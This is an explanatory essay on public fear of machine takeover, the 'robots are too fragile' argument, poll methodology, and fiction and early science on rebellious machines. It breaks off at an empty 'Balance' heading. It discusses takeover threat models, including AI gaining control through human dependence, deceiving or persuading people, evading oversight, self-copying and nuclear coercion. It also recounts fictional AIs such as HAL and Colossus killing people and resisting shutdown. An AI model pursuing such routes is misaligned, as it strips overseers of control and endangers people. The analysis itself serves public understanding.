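# Public fear of machine takeover, and the argument that robots are too fragile to be a threat

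## The fear, the argument against it, and how opinion is measured

Fear of machine takeover is the fear that machines will one day rule or destroy humanity. Its modern form is about a century old, and people usually picture a metal body that walks and shoots, like the skeletal robots in the Terminator films. Engineers often reply with the fragility argument, which holds that robots can't conquer anyone because real ones fall over, break, get stuck and run out of power.

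The fear of machine takeover and the reply that robots are too fragile raise three questions that people often treat as one. The first is what people fear, which surveys can measure within limits. The second is why they fear it. A survey might find that people who watch films about machine takeover are more afraid than others, but this wouldn't show that the films cause the fear, since fearful people may simply choose such films. The third is whether the fragility of robots is a reason to be less afraid. Surveys can't answer that, because it depends on whether the argument is sound.

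### Robots, AI systems and agents

A robot, in the ordinary sense, is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whether it steers itself or a person steers it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the term more narrowly. Its current standard, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), requires a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", so an arm that only copies a distant operator's movements is a "robotic device", not a robot. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps that rule. The ordinary sense works better for a history of public fear, because someone watching a video of a walking machine usually cannot tell whether an operator is controlling it off camera. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two legs and two arms.

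Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it. It comes in degrees and is separate from motive. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat has some autonomy, but nobody thinks it wants anything. Teleoperation is the opposite, with a person controlling the machine from a distance. ISO gives bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. Many machines combine the two, with an operator choosing the direction while the machine keeps its own balance.

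Artificial intelligence (AI) does not need a body. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as one that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Member countries revised the definition in 2023. The older wording was "real or virtual", and the change was sensible because virtual effects, such as an emptied bank account, are also real.

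An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over many steps, using computers and online services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions agents creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent could in principle operate a robot, but none of these tasks requires one.

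### Takeover and the fears that resemble it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Temporary computer failures would not qualify, and neither would a government's decision to give software a task that the government could later take back.

Specialists more often write about "loss of control" than about takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This overlaps with takeover but differs from it, because a system could escape control without governing anything. The review also separates active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions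 that they have less control themselves. Stories of robot revolt are almost always about the active kind. Experts disagree greatly about how likely such scenarios are, with some finding them implausible and others considering even human extinction plausible.

Three other fears sit close to this one, and the fragility of robots bears on each of them differently.

- Job loss leaves the owners of the machines in charge; what workers lose is their income. Clumsy robots offer some comfort to a bricklayer and none to a copywriter whose competitor is a program.
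- An accident is a failure at a task, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice or a robot arm's dropped load. Here fragility makes matters worse, because a heavy machine that topples over is a danger to whoever is standing next to it.
- Misuse means that a person directs the machine to do harm. The person stays in command, and may need the machine to work only once.

These risks overlap somewhat. Someone could misuse an AI system by instructing it to undermine human control, which could lead to a takeover. But the risks differ enough that a person can worry a great deal about one and not at all about another.

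Surveys often group different fears about AI together. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, combines eight questions into one scale of "Concerns about AI". The items include losing a job to AI, AI-generated scam calls, and an AI robot that recommends a cancer treatment. The scale has an alpha of 0.87, which means that people who worry about one item tend to worry about the others too. That makes it a decent measure of general unease, but two people with the same score may fear quite different things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey experiment, is better for distinguishing these fears because it has separate groups of questions for loss of human control and the replacement of workers.

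### The fragility argument, premise by premise

People usually make the fragility argument as a joke or an aside. Written out, it has three premises:

1. A takeover needs physical force.
2. Robots would have to supply that force.
3. Robots are too weak and unreliable to supply it.

Therefore, no takeover threatens.

The argument is valid. If a takeover requires force, force requires capable robots, and there are no capable robots, then there can be no takeover. But the argument needs all three premises to establish its conclusion, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

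Even if robots are as incapable as the argument holds, and no person would ever fight on a machine's behalf, AI systems might still end up running things that people cannot do without. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing among the critical settings where an AI system's access matters most. If removing the systems meant losing the services, people might never dare to do it, and the systems would have gained control without force. A defender of premise 1 can answer that somebody could always shut the systems down, and that only force would stop them. The dispute is then over whether dependence alone can hold people back, and for how long.

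Premise 2 fails if people provide the force that a takeover needs. An AI system that could pay, deceive or persuade enough soldiers, police officers and hired criminals would not need robots. The same review lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, planning, evading oversight and self-copying, but not bodily strength. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't prove that bodies are irrelevant, but it does indicate where specialists are looking for the danger. The natural defence of premise 2 is that too few people would cooperate, or that the rest would notice in time, but this is a claim about people, and the state of robotics has no bearing on it.

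Premise 3 can fail because robots improve, or because they were never as weak as the argument requires. The premise is about all robots, but the usual evidence for it is film of humanoids falling over. ISO also lists wheeled and tracked robots, which are much less likely to fall over. Unreliability also matters less when there are many machines. If only one in ten reaches its target, ten out of a hundred still do.

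A related argument still applies even if premises 1 and 2 are both false. Lasting control requires power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and people do most of that work. Until AI systems are self-sufficient, meaning they can maintain their power, chip supply and repairs without human labour, they could not get rid of people without ruining themselves. This argument is serious but more limited, because it counts much more against extinction than against takeover, since a system in control could keep people working.

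The claim that robots are too weak to be a threat may refer only to today's robots or to all future robots as well, and the strength of the argument depends greatly on which is meant.

If premise 3 is about robots today, an engineer can check it by observation, but the argument then shows only that robots can't take over at present, and that could change as they improve. The cartoonist Randall Munroe kept to this limit in *Robot Apocalypse* by assuming no technological advances. The argument gives a worried person the permanent reassurance they want only if premise 3 covers all future robots as well. Footage of robots falling over can't support a forecast with no end point, which would need some reason why machines can never move over a hillside as well as a goat does. A third version says that robots will stay feeble long enough for people to put other protections in place. This version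 is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it should be willing to estimate both when robots will stop being feeble and when the protections will be ready.

None of these objections makes a takeover likely. They remove one reason for calm, but others remain. Some experts think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These arguments may or may not be sound, but they do not depend on robots being fragile.

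### How to read a poll about machines

Pollsters estimate what a whole population thinks by questioning a small part of it. The first thing to find out about a poll is how they chose that part.

In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, builds its regular panel by drawing home addresses at random from across the United States. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers recruited through advertisements, websites or social media. The pollster then weights their answers so that the mix of ages, sexes and other traits resembles the population. Both kinds of panel may answer online, so an "online poll" may use either. With volunteers, nobody can know the chance that a given person saw the invitation and accepted it, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research explains in *Sampling Methods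 for Political Polling* (2022). Weighting corrects for the traits that the pollster measured, but it cannot be relied on to correct for others. In a poll about AI, an unusual interest in technology could be one of those unmeasured traits.

Some volunteers also click through a survey just to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. Careless answers like these distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If 5% of a sample will say yes to anything, an opinion that 1% of people hold shows up at about 6%, while one that half of them hold rises only to 52.5%. So an opt-in finding that a small minority expects imminent extermination deserves more suspicion than a finding near 50%. Pew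 adds that opt-in surveys can perform about as well as more traditional ones for some purposes, including election polling.

Researchers have also recently begun to argue about AI survey respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes a 2025 test by the political scientist Sean Westwood, in which a fairly basic AI bot passed nearly all the commonly used online survey filters. The threat looks greater in surveys that take volunteers than in those where the pollster picks the household first. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is far easier than staying for months in a managed panel that checks devices and identities, and that nobody has shown a bot can do the latter. One of them works for a panel company, and the journal they sent the reply to rejected it, but the distinction is fair.

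The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who gets picked for a probability sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 500 people out of 1,000 say yes, *p* is 0.5 and the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The pollster can report 50% and expect the true figure to lie between 47% and 53%. Over many such polls, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true figure.

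The margin is widest when 50% say yes and shrinks to just under 2 points when only 10% do. The maximum margin falls slowly as samples grow, to 2.2 points for 2,000 people, but rises quickly for subgroups. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200 people within a sample of 1,000. Weighting usually widens the margin further, and no margin accounts for a badly worded question. Opt-in polls sometimes report a plus-or-minus figure called a "credibility interval", which relies on a statistical model whose assumptions may be hard to check. AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) warns against treating it as a margin of sampling error.

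Wording matters at least as much as sampling, and on this subject three words cause most of the confusion.

Asking how "concerned" people are measures a feeling. The polling firm YouGov has asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reused the question. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can truthfully answer "very concerned" because of what is at stake. Asking whether a disaster is "likely" measures a judgement of probability, and a person may think it likely but too far off to worry about. Asking whether it is a "high risk" combines the chance of the event with how bad it would be, and the answers don't show how each respondent weighed the two.

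A survey can ask how likely people think a risk is separately from whether they think reducing it should be a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event for a probability, their confidence in it, and how much they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A person can, without contradiction, give a low probability and strongly agree with the last item. However, that item can overstate support, because some people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

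A single poll cannot show whether fear is rising or falling. To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same kind of sample the same question again, with identical wording and answer options. If they ask about "concern" one year and "likelihood" the next, any difference may come from the wording. Even if they repeat the question exactly, both polls have sampling error. With two separate probability samples of 1,000 and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points, so an apparent rise from 50% to 53% may be due to sampling error alone.

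## Rebellious machines in fiction and early computing, to 1999

In some stories about machines that turn on people, an artificial creature or a robot does the fighting itself. In others, the machine may be unable to move at all, and it wins because people have put it in charge of something they need, such as their air supply or their missiles. The argument that robots are too fragile to be a threat applies only to the first kind of story, and the second kind is almost as old.

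### Creatures and robots that fight

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave later writers the figure of a maker who loses control of what he has made, although the novel contains no machine and no takeover. Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature out of material from dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, then abandons it in disgust. The creature is much stronger than a man, and it strangles Victor's young brother, his best friend and his bride. It also demands a mate, whom Victor half builds and then tears to pieces because he worries that the two would have children and that a population of such creatures, unlike a single one, could endanger the whole human race.

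In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots defeat humanity through their numbers and with weapons that people gave them. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of an artificial living substance rather than metal. A factory mixes it in vats and shapes it into workers who look like people. Governments buy robots as soldiers, employers replace their workers with them, and by the time the robots revolt, women have stopped having children. The robots kill everyone except a builder, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

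After their victory, Čapek's robots nearly die out. They wear out after about twenty years and cannot reproduce, one of the human characters has burned the only instructions for making more, and the robots have killed almost everyone who could have helped. The play ends with two robots who have fallen in love, and a hint that life may continue through them. Readers mostly forgot these details. By the 1930s "robot" usually meant a metal man, and Čapek protested in a 1935 newspaper article that he had never had sheet metal and cogwheels in mind.

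Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) did much to establish the popular image of the robot as a metal figure. An inventor builds a female robot and gives it the face of Maria, a woman whom the city's workers trust. The false Maria incites them to smash the machines that run the city, and the damage floods their own homes. The robot does its harm by impersonating Maria, while people supply all the physical force, and the crowd eventually burns it at the stake. It also acts on orders, first from the city's ruler and then from the inventor, who wants revenge on him, so in today's terms the plot is closer to misuse than to takeover.

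Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, found the plot of the murderous creation tiresome. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" and treated it as a prejudice that robot makers would have to deal with. His robots are industrial products with built-in safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
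2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

In many of the stories, a robot obeys the Laws and still produces a result nobody wanted. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), that result is a takeover. Four giant computers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have come to read the First Law as a duty to humanity as a whole, and they have concluded that humanity is safest if they stay in charge. They remove opponents from influential posts by arranging small economic failures, which kill nobody and which hardly anyone notices.

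### Machines in charge of what people need

Some eighty years earlier, Samuel Butler had described machines taking over because people depend on them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has outlawed machinery, where he may be tried for bringing machines back just because he owns a watch, according to an essay in Sci Phi Journal. The ban stems from "The Book of the Machines", an old text that fills three chapters of the novel. Its author argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals ever did, and that they need people to reproduce, just as red clover needs bees. Men already spend their lives feeding engines with coal, he writes, and people couldn't simply give machines up, because without any, even knives and clothes, they would be extinct within six weeks. The Erewhonians therefore destroyed every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years,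 a limit they set after long arguments over a type of laundry mangle.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. In 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, he wrote a letter to a newspaper calling for a war to the death against machines. Two years later, in another letter to the same paper, he described machines as extensions of the human body that would help humanity evolve. A writer in *Erewhon* takes this second view but loses the argument.

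Later fiction applied Butler's idea to computers. HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls HAL the most famous example in science fiction of an artificial superintelligence. HAL has no body, but it kills one astronaut with a small remote-controlled craft and three more, who are in hibernation, by switching off their life support. It then refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. HAL loses because Bowman can still get in through an emergency airlock and disconnect its memory piece by piece.

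The designers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) remove that weakness themselves. They seal the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal inside a mountain so that no enemy can interfere with it, then find that they can't interfere with it either. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link. When the two governments cut the connection, each machine launches a missile, and the governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet target. From then on, people do what Colossus orders, although it has no arms or other robotic parts. Soviet agents shoot one of their own country's scientists at its command. When engineers secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos. It is still in power when the film ends.

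Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* groups both films with *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, two 1964 films about nuclear attacks that the leaders on both sides fail to stop. The grouping suggests that audiences feared these computers partly because of the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear arsenals already existed, and a government had only to connect a computer to one to put the whole world at risk.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) combines the two kinds of story. Its machine, Skynet, begins like Colossus, as a computer network that the United States trusts with its defence. It decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains that Skynet fires American missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. After the war, automated factories build robots, first patrol machines that hunt the survivors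 and later Terminators, which have metal skeletons under living skin and can pass for people to get inside human shelters.

In *The Terminator*, Skynet does most of its damage with missiles, before its robots start fighting. The human resistance has defeated Skynet by 2029, so Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. The argument that robots are too fragile to be a threat applies only to the fighting after the missile attack. But the Terminator's metal skeleton was easier to put on a poster than a computer network, and it later became a common picture for news about AI.

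*The Matrix* (1999) is unusual among these works in addressing where the machines get their electricity. Humans black out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines farm human bodies for energy instead. The physics is poor, since a person has to consume more energy in food than the body gives off. But like *R.U.R.*, the film raises the problem that machines might still need people after defeating them.

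### What scientists expected

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed much of the theory of computing, raised the possibility of machine takeover in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society (Turing, 1951). He predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as *Erewhon* describes.

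Turing was more cautious in his other talk of that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), which he gave on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May. He granted that people might keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that humans as a species would still feel "greatly humbled". He compared the danger with being overtaken by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because those animals have shown little sign of getting cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if they did overtake people, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

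None of this involved robot bodies. Turing told listeners that a computer could imitate any other calculating machine but would never replace a bulldozer. He hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, which he considered futile and likely to produce something as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a fuller account of how people might lose control of machines. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as the number of pieces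 and how freely they could move. Occasionally it stopped playing to analyze its past games and adjust the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

A program that changes its own strategy is hard to follow, especially if it runs fast. Wiener worried mainly that people would react too slowly to control such machines. A driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes are perfect. Similarly, a machine can have a working off switch, but its owners "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output. The owner could be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that no one will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

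Wiener thought that armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that got the country destroyed. It would have done exactly what its makers told it to do, without rebelling. Wiener compared this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until the boy nearly drowns.

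Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own and, barring malfunctions, only carries out its programmers' intentions. This is a fair reply to Butler, and to Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters. It is a weaker reply to the bottle factory example, because the factory ruins its owner without having a will of its own. Others took Wiener's side. As History of Information records, the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler opened their 1962 *Science* article by quoting the war-game warning.

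I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) added the idea that a good enough machine could design a better one. He reasoned that this would cause an "explosion", leading either to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

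Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made the argument famous. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

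People who quote the passage often drop the condition, as Gizmodo has pointed out. They also tend to leave out the opening claim of Good's 1965 paper, that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made the passage's point, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Kubrick hired him as an adviser on *2001*. Good changed his mind in an autobiographical note of 1998, writing that "survival" in the opening claim should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

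Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was the most confident of the group and the only one who built robots for a living. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, that machines may become more intelligent than humans fairly soon, and that machines will then dominate. He imagined machines ruling the world in 2050, with people working for them. His laboratory's robots, the "Seven Dwarfs", were small wheeled vehicles that could learn to avoid obstacles.

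Warwick was easy to criticize because his Dwarf robots fell so far short of his forecast, but the weak point of his argument is its third step, not the size of his robots. Intelligence, hands, numbers and a drive to compete all helped humans to dominate other animals, and a machine could be intelligent without having the other three. Good at least saw that the machine's aims mattered, and Wiener's examples show how a machine with a badly chosen aim could do harm without any drive to rule.

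### "Electronic brains" in newspapers and early surveys

The public learned about computers mostly from newspapers. In February 1946 the US Army and the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia presented ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer, to the press. The mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers, which took one second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell itself would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target, and a person with a desk calculator would have needed three days to do the calculation.

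In *ENIAC* (1995), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin examined how reporters described the ENIAC computer. She collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and analysed mainly their headlines, sorting the nouns, adjectives and verbs. The press called ENIAC an "electronic brain", a "wizard", a "man-made robot brain" and even a "mathematical Frankenstein". Newspapers passed over a group photograph of the eight men responsible and printed pictures of a huge room of wires and lights, with tiny people walking about in it. Martin thought these people looked like servants of the machine, as in *Metropolis*.

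Some writers objected to the term "electronic brain" at the time. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote a sober article about it for *Nature*. When the London *Times* covered that article under the headline "An Electronic Brain", he sent a letter of protest, which the paper printed under a heading that called the term misleading. Other British newspapers kept using the term.

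Martin argued that such headlines shaped how people saw computers for decades. But her evidence covers only what newspapers printed, since she had no survey of readers from 1946. She also assumed that her clippings were typical of the press as a whole, but they may not be, because they came from the papers of two computer pioneers in the files of a lawsuit.

Engineers and AI researchers helped journalists create the myth of the thinking machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* blames ENIAC's engineers, who presented it as an autonomous, intelligent machine and kept the six women who operated it out of sight. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, found the main elements of the myth in articles that leading AI researchers wrote for *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. The thinking machine was not always portrayed as a threat. *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic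 Brain* discusses *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a romantic comedy in which sailors use their ship's computer to win at roulette. In the stories that *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* surveys, the most common theme is that people remain responsible for their own decisions, and fear comes second.

The earliest substantial opinion research on computers was Robert S. Lee's *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970 and based on a 1963 US survey. Lee asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements and looked for groups of statements whose answers rose and fell together. According to the summary in Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), he found two. One described the computer as an instrument of human purposes (the "beneficial tool" view), and the other as a fairly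 autonomous being (the "awesome thinking machine" view). The two views were independent, so whether someone held one did little to predict whether they also held the other.

Martin borrowed Lee's phrase for a 1993 article, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*, in which she traced the second view to the press. The two studies are consistent, but they do not establish that press coverage caused this view. Lee's interviews took place seventeen years after the ENIAC headlines, and by then people had also seen films, heard scientists and in some cases worked with computers.

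Later surveys found more worry, though not clearly about takeover. Morrison (1983), in *A Survey of Attitudes toward Computers*, repeated Lee's study with students at an Australian university. The strongest pattern in their answers concerned lost jobs, dehumanisation and the power of computers over people's lives, whereas the strongest pattern in Lee's study was the view of computers as a beneficial tool. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. But Lee had surveyed a different population, adults in the United States, and the strength of a pattern measures how much people disagree about something, which may not match how worried they are on average.

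In 1984, Noble and O'Connor asked users of a computerised library catalogue at the same university to respond to 15 such statements, many of them Lee's. They kept 271 sets of answers after discarding about a third as incomplete or careless. Distrust of computers accounted for 17.9% of the variation in the answers, and enthusiasm for 13.9%. Yet 95.6% of the users accepted the catalogue.

On the individual statements, low scores meant agreement. The statement that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands averaged 3.1, while the statement that computers have minds of their own, which the user cannot alter, averaged 5.7. These library users worried more about people misusing computers than about computers acting on their own. They were volunteers at one university, so the result can't be generalized to the public.

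American surveys of the period also show little sign that people expected an uprising. Ahl (1976), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*, described most respondents as remarkably optimistic about the benefits of computers in areas such as education. Young people had a broader view than adults of what computers could do in the same survey, where 80% of adults but only 57% of young people thought computers were best suited to monotonous, repetitive tasks (Creative Computing, 1976). In a national Harris poll at the end of the decade, 60% said computers had improved the quality of life, slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, and 80% believed they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly (The Christian Science Monitor, *US weighs computers*).

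## The argument that a robot uprising would break down, 2005 to 2015

In November 2005 Daniel H. Wilson, who had just finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, published *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a mock survival manual for a war against machines. Its chapters include "How to Stop a Modular Robot" and "How to Survive a Car Chase with an Unmanned Ground Vehicle". Gerson, who covered the book for the university, reported that Wilson considered the advice factual but asked people not to take him seriously. The Kurzweil Library's *Man vs. Machine* (2006) reprints *Wired* magazine's verdict that he was "only half joking".

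The serious half was a defence of robots. Willamette Week's *Mr. Roboto* traces the book to Wilson's annoyance, as a graduate student, that Hollywood and the mass media portrayed robots as villains. He told Hogg (2011) that he had used familiar themes from pop culture "to convey real information", and the book also surveys the prototypes of its day. Microsoft's announcement of a talk by Wilson, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, mentions giant walkers and robots built like insects, dogs and snakes.

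Much of the advice concerns what robots can sense. Wilson told The World (2014) that his first tip was to attack the sensors, because they are the most delicate part and damaging them gives a person time to run. The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted more tips in *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2006), which advises people to hide in street traffic or near waterfalls, where noise confuses the machines, to smear themselves with mud to mask their body heat, and to put stones in their shoes to defeat software that recognises a person's walk.

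Schneier's readers suggested other weaknesses. One pointed out that real rescue robots had serious trouble with plastic bags, which wrapped around sensors and got caught in motors. Another, judging by his iPod, said a robot's batteries would last seven or eight hours at most. A third replied that people need fuel too, and that an army of robots might cope better than people when supplies fail.

Wilson's robots have weaknesses, but they can still chase people and are dangerous enough that people need tips on escaping, so none of this is quite the fragility argument. The claim that robots would hardly get out of the room came seven years later.

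### Munroe's uprising, machine by machine

In August 2012 the cartoonist Randall Munroe, whose first job after college was working on robots at NASA, answered a reader who had asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. He assumed that every existing machine suddenly turned on people, with no advance in technology. Munroe said the uprising wouldn't last long, because the machines would soon stop working or get stuck against the nearest wall.

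Munroe also assumed that the machines would attack "blindly", which matters as much as the limit on technology because it rules out planning, waiting and cooperation. Those abilities made the computers in *Colossus* and *The Terminator* dangerous. However, his assumption that all the machines would rebel at once favored the machines.

In Munroe's scenario, most of the robots do badly. Laboratory robots charge at the door, crash into it and fall over. The few that get through have to cross the rubber threshold, and hours later most of these are in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers. Phones can run up credit card bills, or vibrate off kitchen tables and perhaps land on a toe. Factory arms are large and strong, but they can't move from their spot, so people can walk away. A person can escape a battlebot (a remote-controlled fighting machine built for contests) by sitting on the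 kitchen counter, and destroy it by letting the sink overflow. Bomb-disposal robots are more menacing, but there are few of them and most are in storage. Munroe thought a couple of firefighters could deal with any armed prototype that got loose in seconds.

Cars are a harder case. Parked cars, he argued, would do little, because a car of 2012 had hardly any means of seeing where it was going without a driver. Moving cars would endanger the people inside them, so he estimated how many there are. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, at an average of around 30 miles per hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 100 billion hours of driving a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average number of cars on the road at any moment is

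100,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11.4 million,

which Munroe rounds to ten million. The speed is a guess, but the answer doesn't depend on it much: 40 miles per hour gives 8.6 million cars and 25 gives 13.7 million. It is also an average over day and night, so an attack at rush hour would catch more people.

Munroe expected the cars to take "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one". If only one in a hundred of those cars killed its driver, about 114,000 people would die, more than three times as many as died on American roads in the whole of 2012. He expected fewer deaths because drivers could still steer, through a mechanical link to the wheels, and pull the parking brake. That defence depends on the assumption of no technical advance, because it would not work in a car that has cameras and steers by electronic signal.

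### The two cases he took seriously

Munroe thought military drones were the closest existing thing to the Terminator, and he granted that they would be pretty dangerous. But he argued that they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and that many would be on the ground when the uprising began, unable to get through the hangar doors. This is a good reason to think that drones couldn't occupy a country. However, it depends on how people behave, since ground crews would have to refuse to refuel and rearm the drones, and any drone already in the air could still fire the missiles it carried.

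Nuclear weapons worried him most. He wrote that a launch requires people in theory, but computers carry and display the information at every level of the decision, and they could show false information. Some of the people who received a false order might ignore it, "but some certainly wouldn't". In this scenario people would launch the weapons, so the best-known statement of the fragility argument contains a counterexample to one of its premises, that robots would have to do the fighting.

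Munroe's answer was that machines would have to survive to replace humanity, but not to destroy it. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which drives sudden currents through wires and can burn out circuits. The pulse from an ordinary nuclear explosion has a fairly short range, but computers tend to be near people, so the machines would also hit themselves. The pulse from an explosion in the upper atmosphere reaches much farther, and Munroe suggested that a few lucky strikes there could wipe out the machines almost completely.

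The physical evidence for the last claim is mixed. In July 1962, the United States' Starfish Prime test set off a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific. About 300 street lights went out in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, but most electrical equipment there kept working. Modern microchips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962, so the same explosion would probably do more damage now, though nobody can be sure how much. Armed forces protect some of their command systems with metal enclosures and surge protectors, which keep out much of the electromagnetic pulse, so machines that had taken over a nuclear arsenal might be running on some of the best-protected computers in the world.

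A program with copies in a hundred places could also lose most of them and keep running. And machines could threaten to use nuclear weapons without starting a war. Governments have done so for decades, although carrying out the threat would be ruinous for both sides, and the computer in *Colossus* ruled the same way. The danger of EMP might keep machines from launching everything they had, but it wouldn't stop them from using the threat to give orders. They would have a better reason to avoid a nuclear war if they still relied on people for electricity and repairs.

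Munroe ended by asking whether the machines had ever played tic-tac-toe, a joke about the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer learns from the game that nobody can win a nuclear war. The example weakens the argument that a robot uprising would break down, since the computer's hardware works perfectly in the film and humanity survives because of what the computer concludes.

Readers mostly remembered the part of Munroe's essay about doors. io9's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out* described the uprising as "pretty innocuous" and left out drones and missiles, and Boing Boing found Munroe "rather sanguine", given how useless robots are in the field. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* (2012) did cover the nuclear arsenal. It also quoted a website called Armed Robots, which called the cuddly robots of the day the forerunners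 of machines more agile than any basketball player, but it still concluded that people could probably stop worrying. Munroe had described an attack by the machines of 2012, but within days readers were treating his essay as a general reason for calm.

### Balance
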